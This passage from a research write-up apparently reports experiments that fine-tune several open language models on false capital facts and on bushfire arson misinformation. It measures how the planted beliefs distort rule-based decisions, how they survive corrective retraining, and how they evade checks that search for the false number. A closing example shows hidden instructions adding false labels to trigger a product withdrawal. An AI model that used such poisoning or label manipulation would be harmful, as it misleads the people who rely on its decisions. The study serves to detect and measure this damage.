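S_j is the group of four cities in the question, and S_j^c is the other four. For each group, ℓ measures how strongly the model favours "true" over "false" as the answer. Subtracting one group's ℓ from the other's cancels any general tendency to answer "true". The function σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and a value of at least 0.5 counts as a yes.

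Each city has its own code of seven yes-or-no values, and the program chooses the city whose code differs least from the model's answers. Any two codes differ in four places, so the program can correct a single wrong answer. It can choose the false capital over the true one only if the model's answers match the false capital's code on at least three of the four questions where the two codes differ, or on two if the tie-break also favours it. The rule is fixed, so the program's choice can change only if the model's answers change.

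In the main experiment, each false fact appeared in 1,000 statements. The "direct" column below shows how often the poisoned model preferred the false capital to the true one when completing a simple sentence. The other columns list the truthful control's result first and the poisoned model's second, averaged over five training runs.

| Model | False answer, direct | False capital chosen in the game | Correct choices in the game |
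|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.4% | 2.4% → 6.8% | 84.7% → 79.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
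| Kimi Linear 48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

In the direct test, the poisoned models gave false answers in 95.8–100% of cases. In the game, however, the false capital's share of choices rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points, and most of the models still chose the true capital most of the time. A likely explanation is that training taught them to complete a certain kind of sentence, while their older knowledge still influenced their answers to differently worded questions.

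Accuracy fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points, more than the rise in choices of the false capital can explain. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, but its choices of the false capital rose by only 10.3. The rest of the errors were other cities, because a mixture of answers, some fitting the true capital and some the false one, can point to a third city. Counting only choices of the attacker's answer would miss more than half of the damage to Gemma.

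A model could also answer a direct question correctly and still make a wrong decision based on the same fact. In a smaller experiment with 500 statements per fact, the two smallest models still preferred the true capital for 15 of 33 combinations of country and training run. These facts seemed undamaged, but they accounted for 26 of the 63 choices that changed from correct to false in the smallest model, and 12 of 18 in the next smallest. The preference for the true capital had become much weaker but had not reversed.

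Broad benchmarks were no better at revealing the false facts. On 14,042 general knowledge questions, the poisoned Qwen3.5 model scored 4.39 points below the original but only 0.31 points below the control trained on true statements, so almost all of the loss came from the extra training rather than from the false statements.

### Correcting the fact without repairing the decision

To repair models poisoned with false statements in place of the true ones, Tian and Rizoiu trained them on the true facts. The corrected models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but in the game they chose correctly only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than a random pick from eight cards (12.5%). Clean models that received the same correction chose correctly 88.4% of the time.

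The models' yes-or-no answers had become almost uninformative, because they answered "true" about as often when the correct answer was "false" as when it was "true". The models had not gone back to the false capital, which they chose on only 25 of 825 boards.

This extreme result may not be typical, because it comes from three training runs of a single model, and the loss was much smaller in one run than in the other two. When the false statements appeared beside the true ones instead of replacing them, game accuracy after correction was 82.7%. Correcting Llama and Gemma damaged clean copies as well as poisoned ones, so for those models the harm may come from the extra training itself. Further training that left out the affected countries did not remove the false answers. After it, one set of models gave the false capital for 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121.

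### A false story that outlasts its number

The second part of the study used real misinformation from Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police in New South Wales had taken legal action against 183 people for various reasons and charged 24 over fires they were accused of lighting deliberately, but Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson.

The researchers trained copies of Qwen3.5 on the misleading posts, on corrected versions or on neutral text. They then asked the copies for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. With three training runs and 12 prompts, each condition produced 36 answers.

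| Training text | Answers that asserted arson arrests |
|---|---|
| Misleading posts | 15 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 |

The ten of 12 prompts that did not mention arson produced 13 of the 15 false answers. Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183. Others kept the story but changed the figure, for example to 13 arrests. A check that searched for the false number would therefore have missed more than half of the false answers. The number of false answers also varied between training runs, from two to eight out of 12.

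The researchers changed the number and the wording separately to find out which part of the posts led to the false story. Passages that mentioned arrests for arson led to false claims of arrests in 58.3% of answers when they gave the correct number, 24, and in 66.7% when they gave 183. Passages that described charges led to no such claims with either number. Each condition had only 12 answers, but the difference appeared in all three training runs.

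In a final test, the researchers asked models how many people police had charged and based a decision on whether the answer exceeded 50 or 100. The true number exceeds neither. Models trained on the misleading posts gave the wrong result in 86 of 96 cases, compared with 68 for neutral text and 48 for corrected posts. As training on the misleading posts continued, the exact figure of 183 almost disappeared from the models' replies, but wrong results rose from 78 to 86. Models trained on neutral text were also often wrong, so the misleading posts were responsible for only some of the 86 errors.

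In both parts of the study, decisions followed fixed rules, and no person read the briefings or acted on them. The researchers do not suggest that any public model had learned from these posts. The study shows how a false fact can affect a decision, but not how often a person making the decision would notice the mistake.

Decision rules can hide damage or magnify it. Suppose the shop stops selling a product when more than 25% of the posts about it are labelled "faulty". Of 200 posts about one product, 20 report a real fault. If hidden instructions add 20 false labels, the share rises from 10% to 20% and the shop keeps selling the product. If they add 60, the share reaches 40% and the shop withdraws a good product. An employee who read a few of the posts before approving the withdrawal would probably notice that the customers had not complained of a fault.
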